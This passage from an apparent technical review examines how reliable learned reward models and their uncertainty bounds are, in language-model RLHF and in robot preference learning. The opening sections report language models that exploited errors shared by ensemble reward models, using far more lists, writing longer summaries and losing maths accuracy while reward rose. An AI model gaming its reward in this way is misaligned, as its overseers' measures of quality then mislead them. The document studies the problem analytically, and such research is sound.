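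Combining reward models into ensembles helped. A larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, scored the chosen summaries above those of the original language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that all the members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training on the ensemble's reward, the language model used lists in about half its answers. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and lost their numbers. Every member scored these changes favorably, so the ensemble's spread did not reveal the errors.

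Different pretraining data and architectures may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from different developers, one of which was the model in training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved at first but then fell while the average reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how agreement can mislead. Suppose that each of J reward models reports an answer's quality plus an error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

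σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J−1)/J )

while the models' scores vary around their average by, in expectation,

σ² · (1−ρ)(J−1)/J

Suppose five reward models have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.9. The error of their average score has variance 0.92σ², but the expected squared deviation of each score from that average is only 0.08σ². A user who took this spread for the uncertainty and subtracted 1.645 standard deviations from the average would get a nominal 95% lower bound on quality. With normal errors, the bound would hold 69% of the time. Adding models would not help much, because the variance of the average's error never falls below ρσ².

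The scores from an ensemble of reward models cannot by themselves reveal an error that all the models share. Each score is the answer's quality plus the model's error, so if quality were higher by h and every model's error lower by h, the scores would be the same. This holds for any function h that varies between answers and averages to zero, such as a shared bias toward lists. Detecting such an error requires a judgement from outside the ensemble.

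Picking the top-scoring answer makes the problem worse, because that answer tends to have a large positive error. Suppose that 32 answers are equally good, their errors are independent, and a lower bound on each is right 95% of the time. The top answer has the largest error, so its bound is right only if all 32 are, which happens 19% of the time. A correct posterior would be more reliable because its prior would discount an unusually high score, which the spread of an ensemble does not do.

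Afrin and Shihab do prove a bound on the performance of a policy, namely best-of-K sampling. If v limits the variance of the average error, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen answer is worse than the best of the K candidates by at most

2·√( 2v · ln(2K/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the five models above, with K = 32 and δ = 0.05, this is 7.3σ. If quality itself has standard deviation σ, the best and worst of 32 answers typically differ by only about 4σ.

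The bound also needs v, which cannot be calculated from the scores. On GSM8K, where a program can check the answers, the researchers estimated v from 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for such a small sample was about 0.61, compared with a median estimated variance of 0.017. In all 855 configurations, the bound reached the largest value the scoring scale allowed, so it held trivially. The researchers estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs, and say that coverage on real data has not been established.

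*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also works at the level of policies. It proves that if a learned reward is close to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gain from training on the learned reward carries over to the true one. But measuring how close they are requires the true reward, and averaging several reward models reduces the distance only as far as their errors cancel.

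### One reward for people with different aims

The Bradley–Terry likelihood assumes that a single reward lies behind every comparison, although the comparisons usually come from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effect of hidden context, which is anything that influences a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which instructions they followed. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

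This ranking does not depend on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units, including it produces an average gain of 3.2 units. But only 20% prefer the answer that includes it, so the fitted reward puts that answer ln 4, or 1.39, below the other. More comparisons narrow the posterior around this value, and the 95% bound on the loss from leaving the information out falls to zero. The model also predicts new comparisons perfectly, as in the two-option example with the wrong β.

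The fitted reward model ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise to each answer's utility, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

A test of the effect used reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public data set in which people judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Each model then scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The test measured how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

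| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| both, ranked by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the reward model learned a distribution of utilities for each answer, and the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of that distribution. A second version, which assumes normal distributions, reached 20.3%. These distributions describe disagreement between aims, which does not change with more data. They are therefore not posteriors, and the 1st percentile is a cautious score for a single answer, not a confidence bound.

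Later work has mostly made the negative results more precise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 review, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot identify the mix of annotator types. Identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it still averages preferences in the same way because it includes no theory of whose preferences count.

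A reward model that cannot fit the preference data exactly can even reverse the average preference in it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, a and b in one class and c and d in another. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94%, and c to b 64%, a cycle that no single reward can reproduce. Across pairs from different classes, weighted by how often the language model writes each answer, the log odds favour the first class by 0.32 on average, but the fitted reward is lower on average for that class. The numbers are hand-picked and the reversal is slight.

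Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, consider a milder kind of difference between people, where annotators want the same thing but differ in how carefully they choose. They estimate the rewards of answers together with annotators' rationality, derive confidence intervals for the rewards, and use these in best-of-n sampling. The intervals apply to the rewards of answers rather than to the performance of policies.

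### Inferring the reward behind a language model

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian reward inference to a language model's behaviour. They trained a model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the model's output. For each prompt, they paired a text from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's text as preferred. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of fixed features from a pretrained network, much as in the Atari experiments, and the likelihood is Bradley–Terry with a fixed temperature. As a check, they retrained the original model on the posterior mean reward. They report that this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier did.

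That check is sensible and concerns a policy, but it uses only the mean. No stage of the audit computes a performance bound, although doing so would take little computation. The approximate posterior is normal with independent weights, so a policy's return is also normal, and its 5th percentile can be computed from the policy's average features.

Such a bound would depend on a doubtful likelihood, since nobody chose between the paired texts. The trained model's text counts as preferred even when it is the more toxic of the two. Bou and colleagues treat these cases as noise.

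They also update the posterior in rounds, treating a shrinking volume as evidence that the ambiguity is going away and any expansion as a possible sign of a wrong model. Shrinkage is such evidence in a narrow sense, but expansion cannot work as a warning sign. At the optimum of their objective, the new precision of each weight (one over its variance) equals the old precision plus the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood, which is never negative for this likelihood. The variances therefore cannot grow, whatever the data, and even randomly shuffled labels would shrink the posterior. An expansion would only show that the optimisation had not converged.

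### Guarantees from held-out judgements

Conformal prediction uses held-out data, rather than a likelihood, to guarantee coverage. It measures a model's errors on cases with known outcomes and widens the predictions for new cases to match. The widened predictions contain the true outcome at the chosen rate even if the model is bad, provided the new cases resemble the held-out ones. In reward learning, however, the known outcomes are people's choices, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the rewards behind them.

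*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) tries to close this gap. It builds a conformal set of likely choices for a new group of answers, then keeps the reward values that give this set enough probability under a fixed model of feedback, either Bradley–Terry or its extension to rankings. The paper proves finite-sample coverage for the relative rewards of the answers in one group. Because the method uses the feedback model to convert choices to rewards, a wrong β or a mixture of aims can introduce error at that step. The sets may also be very wide. If people split three to one on every pair, a set that contains their choice 90% of the time must include both outcomes for at least 60% of pairs, and it rules out no reward values for those pairs.

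*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) also works with single answers. It estimates how reliable each one is and weights the training comparisons accordingly.

No published work appears to compute a policy-level bound from a reward posterior for a language model and test the bound's coverage. Some methods bound a policy's performance without a posterior. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates a language model's output so that a chosen measure of its risk, including the risk of rare bad answers, stays below a set level. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the language model, but it treats human ratings of harm as the truth. It therefore doesn't address how the ratings relate to people's values, and any error that all the raters share remains.

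*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) splits its data in two. It trains a candidate model on one part, uses the other to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour, and returns no model if the bound is above zero. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), methods of this kind can certify the policy they return but cannot regulate one trained by someone else. Splitting the data protects against the selection effect in best-of-n sampling, because the second part is not used to choose the candidate. But if a learned model scores the unsafe behaviour, the bound covers only the sampling error in those scores, and more test data would tighten the bound without correcting the scoring model's mistakes.

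## Robots that lower their confidence when a feature is missing

Suppose a robot can carry a cup to a table by two paths, 1.0 and 1.2 metres long. Its designer assumed that the owner cares only about length, so the hypothesis space contains two rewards, −1 per metre for someone who likes short paths and +1 per metre for someone who likes long ones. The short path's loss is 0 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so no quantile of its loss can exceed 0.2 under any posterior over the two.

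The owner likes short paths, but the short path here passes over a laptop, which they mind as much as an extra metre. To them the short path is worth −2.0 and the long one −1.2, so taking the short path loses 0.8. The bound is false from the start and stays false however much data the robot sees, because no reward in the hypothesis space produces a loss above 0.2.

Data can even add a second error. If the owner's β is 5 and the learner assumes that value, the owner takes the long path 98% of the time, and each time the learner's odds that they like long paths rise by a factor of 2.7. After ten such choices the odds are 22,000 to one. In another room, with no laptop and paths of 1 and 3 metres, the robot would then take the 3-metre path and report a bound of zero on its loss, although the true loss is 2.

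### A low β as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that is meant to let a robot detect when none of its hypotheses explains what a person does. The method lets β vary along with the reward. A reward that makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal fits best with a high β, but if the behaviour looks poor under every reward, each reward fits best with a β near zero. Bobu and colleagues call this use of β situational confidence.

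For demonstrations, the method works as follows.

1. The designer lists the features and a set of candidate weight vectors θ, all of length 1 so that β has a definite scale.
2. The learner starts with equal probability on every pair of θ and β.
3. After a demonstration x, it multiplies the probability of each pair by exp(−β·θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β·θ·Φ(y)). Here Φ(x) lists the total features of the path x, the weights are costs instead of rewards, and the sum runs over the paths y the person could have shown.
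4. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot treats the input as unexplained. It can ask for clarification, ignore the input, or plan with the resulting posterior.

At β = 0, every path is equally likely under every reward, so a demonstration doesn't change the probabilities of the rewards. A low β therefore makes the robot learn less, even without a threshold.

The sum in step 3 can't be computed exactly for a robot arm. Bobu and colleagues replaced the set of all possible paths with 1,500 paths that a trajectory optimiser produced for random weights. They say this choice has no theoretical justification but works well in practice. They also considered only 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

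Twelve people then guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The three features on the robot's list were smooth and efficient motion, distance from the table, and closeness to the laptop.

| What the person tried to do | On the list? | After one demonstration | After all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | right weights and high β for 10 of 12 people | right weights, β about 1 |
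| keep the cup away from their body | no | nearly equal probability on all weights, lowest β | the same, more strongly |
| keep the cup away from their body, from a different start | no | for some people, laptop weights with high β | low β, slight preference for the laptop |
| keep the cup close to the table | yes | no clear answer | right weights, fairly high β |

The first two rows show the method working as intended. In the first, two careless demonstrations were enough to lower β to about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration. The third row shows the failure that matters most for bounds. Some people who moved the cup away from themselves also happened to keep it clear of the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The last row shows the opposite problem. The mathematically best path drops the cup to the table at once and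 slides it along, but people lowered it gradually, so they looked noisy about a feature that was on the robot's list.

### Corrections by hand

People also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The robot then has to update within moments, which is too little time to calculate over every pair of θ and β. An early version of the method, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), describes a woman who pushes the robot's arm away from herself. If the robot's features don't include distance from people, it can wrongly infer that she wants the arm at a different distance from the table.

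Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort. When a person pushes with joint forces u, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and computes the features of the new path. It then finds u\*, the weakest push that would have changed the features just as much. The estimate is

β̂ = k / ( 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) )

where k is the number of joints and λ says how much people dislike effort. Say that someone pushes with a force of 5. If a push of 4.9 would have had the same effect on the listed features, the estimate is 24 times what it would be if a push of 1 had been enough. In the second case most of the effort went into something the list doesn't describe.

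The robot still has to decide what counts as low. Bobu and colleagues collected single pushes from 12 more people whom they had told which feature to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's list could explain. The estimates were significantly higher for the explained pushes (p = 0.0017). From these data they fitted the distribution of β̂ in both cases, which gives a probability p that the list explains a new push. The weights then change by

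new θ = old θ − α·p·( Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path) )

where α is the step size. Earlier methods always set p to 1. That does harm, since even the unexplained pushes noticeably changed the features on the list.

In the main study, 12 participants, ten of them with a technical background, corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot's list included the relevant feature in one version of each mistake and omitted it in the other. Everyone tried both the new method and the one with fixed β, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the new method left the robot significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method (p = 0.0046),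 but did not find that the robot completed the task or understood them better.

This is good evidence that the method prevents a robot from learning nonsense. But the experimenters chose the desired path and showed it to each participant, so the study did not test people with preferences of their own. It also measured the distance between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path, rather than policy loss. The corrections method keeps only one estimate of the weights, so it has no posterior to take a quantile from.

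### Why the same idea works for predicting people's movements

The use of β as a measure of fit comes from work on avoiding collisions. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a small quadcopter through a room where a person was walking. In the quadcopter's model, the person heads for a known goal by the most direct route, with Boltzmann noise. But the person might step around a coffee spill that the quadcopter couldn't see, or walk to a goal that wasn't in the model.

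The quadcopter keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them at every measurement. A single measurement can change them sharply. Suppose the goal is ten metres ahead and the person can step one metre forward, back, left or right. A step to the left makes the whole walk 1.05 metres longer. The probability of that step is about 0.00003 if β = 10 and 25% if β = 0.05, so seeing it shifts the odds towards the lower value by a factor of about 9,000. Between measurements the probabilities drift back towards equality, so old observations fade. When lower values of β become more likely, the predictions of where the person will go spread out. The planner rejects any point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, after allowing for the most that the quadcopter can stray from its plan.

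Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. One version of the quadcopter estimated β, and the other two fixed it at 0.05 and 10. All three did similarly well when people walked straight to the known goal. With the hidden spill, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, stayed farther from people than the other two, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the version that estimated β reached its goal several seconds sooner.

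The quadcopter with the least confidence in its model of people (β = 0.05) came closer to them than the one that adjusted its confidence, possibly because random steps cancel out. Ten steps in random directions typically end about three steps from the start, so a model of nearly random walking gives very little probability to someone walking ten steps in a straight line. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% limit is optimistic, because they estimate the risk of a whole flight by its single most dangerous moment. They rely on constant replanning to compensate.

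Later work applies the idea to cars. In one test scene from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car crosses a junction at 21 metres per second while another driver pulls out early. The prediction model expects that driver to wait, because the cars around them are waiting. With a confidence estimate, the car detects the possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line, whereas without one it detects it at 5.83 metres and crashes despite full braking. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from that speed, so in this scene only the earlier detection leaves enough room. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work.

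Lower confidence helps these systems because they predict positions. A walker can only go to places on the map, and a model with β = 0 gives every place within reach some probability, including the one where the person actually goes, whatever their reason for going there. But a reward learner that loses confidence falls back on its prior over rewards, and no reward in that prior depends on the missing feature, such as the laptop.

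### What happens to the bound when β falls

The two-path example shows how little this fallback helps a bound. The table gives the 95% bound on the loss from taking the short path when the laptop is beside it, after 200 choices by the owner. The true loss is 0.8 in every row. In the first two rows, the laptop is always beside the short path. In the last two, it is beside the long path in half of the rooms, and the owner took the short path in 102 of the 200 choices.

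| Where the laptop is | The learner's β | Inferred taste | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| always by the short path | fixed at 5 | long paths, almost certainly | 0.2 |
| always by the short path | estimated, about 20 | long paths, almost certainly | 0.2 |
| by either path | fixed at 5 | short paths, 98% | 0 |
| by either path | estimated, about 0.2 | short paths, about 60% | 0.2 |

In the second row, the missing feature raises the confidence estimate. The owner avoids the laptop so reliably that the robot can explain all the data by a strong liking for long paths, with a β four times the real one. This is a small version of the third demonstration scenario of Bobu and colleagues. If the missing feature always accompanies a listed one in the data, the robot has no reason for doubt.

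The estimate does fall when the rooms vary, because length then predicts almost nothing. The posterior moves most of the way back to even odds, and the bound rises from 0 to 0.2. This is an improvement, but 0.2 is the largest loss the hypothesis space allows, and the true loss is 0.8.

Even this gain is temporary. Because a β of 0.2 is not zero, each choice still gives the learner a little evidence. On average the owner takes the short path in 50.8% of the rooms, and after about 11,000 choices at that rate the learner is 95% sure that they like short paths. They do, but the learner then concludes that taking the short path loses nothing, and the bound drops to zero. Estimating β only delays the error, because the joint posterior still settles on the pair of θ and β that fits best.

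So the low β is more useful as a reason to withhold the bound than as a way to widen it. The threshold rule already lets the robot ask its owner for clarification when no reward fits. But withholding bounds helps only when the robot detects that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation is that a wrong hypothesis space can explain the input fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. The problem gets worse as the space gets richer, because some reward will fit almost any single demonstration. They propose gathering more input, and more varied input, until no wrong reward can explain all of it.

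They also say that the method cannot distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people choose. The people who lowered the cup gradually had a preference that was on the list, but still got a low β from a single demonstration. A robot that took this as a sign of a missing feature would ask them to explain something it already had. A designer could also make the reverse mistake, blaming a low β on a careless owner and leaving the list as it is when a feature is missing. A hidden preference makes the bound too low, and only a new feature can fix that, whereas for a careless owner with the right features a lower β gives a sound bound. Inferring the reward and the human model jointly from behaviour alone cannot settle which cause is responsible, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

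The experiments were also small, as Bobu and colleagues point out, with one kind of motion task and a handful of features. They did not measure how often the robot would raise a false alarm or fail to notice a missing feature across varied tasks, and a rule for withholding bounds would need both rates.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use a low β̂ as the signal for a person to teach the robot the missing feature. The person gives what the paper calls a feature trace, moving the arm from a position where the feature is strongest to one where it is absent, for instance from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

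A trace shows only that the feature decreases along the way, not how much the person minds the laptop. People can show this far more easily than they can give exact numbers. Every pair of positions gives one comparison, so a trace with 31 positions provides 465. A small neural network learns to predict which position in a pair has the higher value, using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. It also learns that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot adds the learned feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it could not explain and updates the weights.

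The experiments tested both the features and the rewards built from them. An expert needed only about four traces to teach simple features, such as distance from the table or the laptop, but more for a complicated one that also penalised passing between two objects. Twelve novices with technical backgrounds then taught three features, using ten traces for each. They worked in a simulator because of the pandemic, and several found it awkward to drag a robot arm with a mouse. Even so, their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones.

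Bobu and colleagues then took one feature away from the robot and compared this method with a neural network that learned the reward directly from 27 raw position coordinates and the remaining features. The network learned from whole demonstrations, each with about twice as many positions as a trace. The rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward at every amount of data and, unlike the network's, improved steadily with more data. This was still true when novices taught the missing feature and an expert gave the network's demonstrations.

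The advantage became less reliable when the robot started with an empty list of features. With expert-taught features, the method still did better on rewards that combined two or three features. With the novices' features it had no significant advantage, since the errors in several noisy features add up. The experimenters had also told participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether people can identify what bothers them and then find a movement that expresses it. They give comfort as an example of a feature that may be too abstract to teach this way.

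Neither set of experiments computed a performance bound. A taught feature would improve such a bound a great deal, because the posterior could then include the owner's actual loss. But the robot keeps one trained network for the feature and is uncertain only about the feature's weight, as in the Atari experiments. If the network gives the edge of the laptop half the value it should have, the bound on a path along that edge includes only half the loss, and more data about the weight will not correct this.

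A related method lets a robot learn whole tasks. In shared autonomy, a robot guesses what the person steering it wants and helps them do it, which hinders them if it guesses wrong. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot hands back control when none of the goals it knows explains the steering. It then watches the person finish the task and adds the new goal to the ones it knows. In the paper's user study, this worked better than earlier forms of assistance when the goal was new, and about as well when it was familiar. Handing back control is a better fallback than a prior, because the person then acts on their full preferences, including those the robot cannot represent.

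The methods from 2026 mostly address features that are on the list but that people neglect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* builds on the observation that a feature varies little between demonstrations when someone controls it carefully. To judge how much variation is normal, the robot simulates policies that take each feature into account and policies that ignore it. If distance from the laptop varies as much in the demonstrations as it does under the policies that ignore it, the robot asks about the laptop. In simulation and with a real arm, robots that asked such questions recovered the reward significantly better than robots that asked random questions or only observed. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same signal to correct the posterior before the robot asks people to compare options.

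Both methods assume that someone has supplied the candidate features, by hand, by learning, or by asking a language model what might matter in the task. A language model would probably list a laptop under a cup of coffee, so asking one makes omissions less likely for everyday objects, and it is easy enough that designers should do it. It helps less with a preference peculiar to one owner. *Robots That Know What to Ask* also uses a language model to leave out features that seem irrelevant, since each extra one takes up the person's attention and doubles the number of feature subsets to consider. This filter could drop a feature that matters to the owner, and the robot would then never ask about it.

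### The price of a larger hypothesis space

A longer list of features makes the bounds looser, at least at first. Suppose the designer of the two-path robot adds the laptop to the list. The learner now knows that the owner likes short paths, correctly assumes β = 5, and puts a uniform prior from 0 to 2 on the cost of passing the laptop. The owner repeatedly chooses between the two paths, with the laptop beside the short one, and takes the short path 1.8% of the time.

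| Choices observed | Of which past the laptop | Bound with length only | Bound with the laptop added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

The bound in the last column holds in every row, but it approaches the true loss of 0.8 slowly. Ten choices in a row to avoid the laptop raise the bound slightly, because an owner with a very high cost would make the same choices. The learner gets evidence that the cost is limited only from the occasional trip past the laptop. Someone who compared the two columns without knowing about the laptop would probably prefer the one with the tighter bound.

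Designers can also replace the list of features with a flexible function. For future work, Bobu and colleagues propose switching to a more expressive hypothesis space whenever β is low for every θ, which would take more data and computation. The 2022 experiments suggest how demanding this could be, since their neural network recovered only part of the reward's structure even from demonstrations designed to be as informative as possible.

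If a learner gives each path in each room its own value, with all values from 0 to 2 equally likely, its reward space contains every preference in that range. But choices in one room then give no information about the next, and the 95% bound on the loss from picking a given path in a new room is 1.37, whether the learner has seen no other rooms or a million. Features let a robot generalise from one room to another, but each one the designer leaves out rules out some preference an owner might have. A flexible reward space also makes β less useful as a warning that a feature is missing, because some reward nearly always makes the person look rational.

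A designer who wants to keep a short list of features could add an allowance to the bound for the features it omits. If the omitted features can make any path worse by at most 1 and never better, the true loss exceeds the loss from the listed features by at most 1. For the short path past the laptop, this gives a bound of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, which is above the true loss of 0.8. The allowance has to be added to the worst loss in the hypothesis space, not to a posterior quantile. The robot that had learned to like long paths reported a bound of zero for the 3-metre path in the room without a laptop. Adding 1 still leaves that bound below the true loss of 2, because the missing feature has already corrupted what the robot learned about length. The designer also has to guess the size of the allowance, because it covers features that nobody thought to list.

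## A user study of robots that decide when they have seen enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022, published 2024) tested a Value-at-Risk bound with human demonstrators. Their robot receives one demonstration at a time, each a single action in a single state, and then recomputes a 95% bound on its policy loss. When the bound falls below a threshold, which they call demonstration sufficiency, the robot stops requesting demonstrations. Brown, Cui and Niekum had already proposed stopping this way.

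Checking the bound after every demonstration does not in itself invalidate it. If the model of the person is right, the posterior for a given set of demonstrations is the same regardless of why the robot stopped, so the calibration argument still holds on average over the prior. But if the robot stops while its true loss is above the threshold, its bound must be false.

### Loss compared with acting at random

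People can't easily choose a threshold in units of reward, since the size of a loss depends on how the weights are scaled and how long the task lasts. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = ( V(best; R) − V(π; R) ) / ( V(best; R) − V(random; R) )

They compute this for every reward sampled from the posterior and take the bound from the sorted list, as in Brown and Niekum's algorithm. A value of 0 means the policy is optimal, 1 means it does no better than acting at random, and values above 1 mean it does worse than random. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot has to close at least 70% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour. Trinh and colleagues consider thresholds above 0.5 unreasonable.

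The study also tested a lower bound on the robot's percentage improvement over a baseline policy that the person supplies. That percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the baseline earns 10 and the robot 15, the improvement is 50%, but adding 90 to every return reduces it to 5%. The shift doesn't affect normalised loss, which is 0.25 in both cases if the best policy originally earns 20 and the random one 0.

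The random policy is a weak standard in dangerous tasks. If only crashes matter, and a random driver crashes twenty times on a trip while the best driver never does, a normalised loss threshold of 0.3 allows six crashes. The same threshold can therefore be strict in one task and lax in another.

Normalising also doesn't correct a wrong β, because Trinh and colleagues, like Brown and Niekum, first fix the scale of the weights (here, so that their squares add up to 1). In the earlier example with two features and true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a learner that assumes β = 10 on this scale settles on weights of about 0.999 and 0.043. If the robot then has to choose between one unit of the first feature and five of the second, it chooses the first option, and with enough data its bound falls to zero. Under the true weights the options are worth 0.8 and 1.0, so the robot loses 0.2. Choosing at random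 would lose 0.1 on average, so its normalised loss is 2.

### Simulations with perfect and careless demonstrators

In the 2022 version of the experiments, which used perfect demonstrators, the bounds approached zero within five or six demonstrations. With either stopping rule, the bound was right in at least 95% of the simulated worlds. The normalised-loss rule needed fewer demonstrations. The improvement rule was more conservative, and the robot more often kept asking for demonstrations when its policy was already good enough.

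The published version covers four environments and compares the bounds with two simpler stopping rules. The convergence rule stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. It needed few demonstrations, but its accuracy was low and varied a lot. The validation rule sets some demonstrations aside and checks the policy against them. It needed a great many demonstrations, especially when the states were continuous, and its accuracy was still low.

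The accuracy figures are not quite comparable. In the 2022 version, the convergence rule counted as accurate only if the final policy was optimal everywhere, while a bound counted as accurate if it was at least as high as the true loss. A nearly perfect policy would therefore fail the first test, while a poor policy would pass the second if its bound was high enough. The bounds still have an advantage, because the simpler rules give no estimate of how bad the policy might be.

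The robot can also choose which state to see demonstrated next. Trinh and colleagues have it ask about the state with the highest VaR bound on its loss, which cut the share of states it needed by about 13%. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the loss from a starting state may come from a much later decision, where a demonstration would be more useful. In their simulations, asking by VaR roughly matched their own method on a grid where the agent could start anywhere, but fell behind on a grid with only two starting squares.

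To test the effect of mistakes in the demonstrations, Trinh and colleagues made a growing share of them suboptimal. The robot was right about whether it had seen enough over 95% of the time until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False positives, in which it stops although its true loss is above the threshold, stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The 20% limit matters more for safety, because the opposite error, asking for more when it has seen enough, only means the person gives some extra demonstrations.

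The simulated mistakes were random, so they tended to cancel out. With the short-sighted walker from the earlier example, the robot would compute a bound of zero after a single walk and stop, and the noise test would not reveal the problem.

### Eleven people and three stopping rules

Trinh and colleagues recruited 11 people aged 18 to 55 on a university campus. Each taught a robot online in six rounds, one for every combination of two tasks and three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. The rule based on the bound used a threshold of 0.3, the convergence rule required three demonstrations without a change, and the validation rule set aside every fifth demonstration.

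In the grid world, participants received a randomly generated reward, displayed as colour-coded weights, and had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding low-reward squares. In the driving task, they chose their own reward weights for three lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. When the robot stopped, they watched its policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intentions.

| Stopping rule | Grid: share of states needed | Grid: mean rating | Driving: share of states needed | Driving: mean rating |
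|---|---|---|---|---|
| bound on normalised loss | 0.22 | 4.31 | 0.25 | 4.15 |
| convergence | 0.45 | 3.47 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| validation set | 0.64 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

The bound needed significantly fewer states than either alternative in both tasks (p < 0.05 for each comparison). The differences in ratings were not significant (p between 0.05 and 0.1). Trinh and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the rating scale differently from one another. Their test, Kruskal–Wallis, treats the three sets of ratings as if they came from different people. A paired test would have removed much of that variation by comparing each person's ratings with one another.

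Three of the six mean ratings also cannot be averages of 11 whole numbers. For example, the possible values nearest to 4.31 are 4.27 and 4.36. Either the participants did not each give exactly one rating, they could give fractions, or the table contains an error.

On average, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid world and 8% of those in the driving task were suboptimal. Both figures are below the 20% at which false positives became a problem in simulation, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to real human noise. That would follow if people's mistakes resembled the simulated ones, but the percentages don't show whether participants slipped at random or kept making the same mistake. The driving figure is also ambiguous because participants wrote their own rewards. A suboptimal demonstration may be a slip, or the weights may not capture what the participant wants.

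The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrator at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people chose informative demonstrations, whereas the simulation picked states at random. This is plausible, but a bound that is too low, as Brown and Niekum's often were at a high β, also makes a robot stop early. We could tell the two explanations apart by the true loss when the robot stopped, but not by the number of demonstrations.

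### Ratings and true losses

The study shows that people can work with such a robot, and that it needs less input from them than the alternatives, with no sign that they like the result less. The study does not show how often the bounds held. Ratings measure how a policy looks to someone watching it, so a policy rated 4 might have a normalised loss of 0.1 or 0.4.

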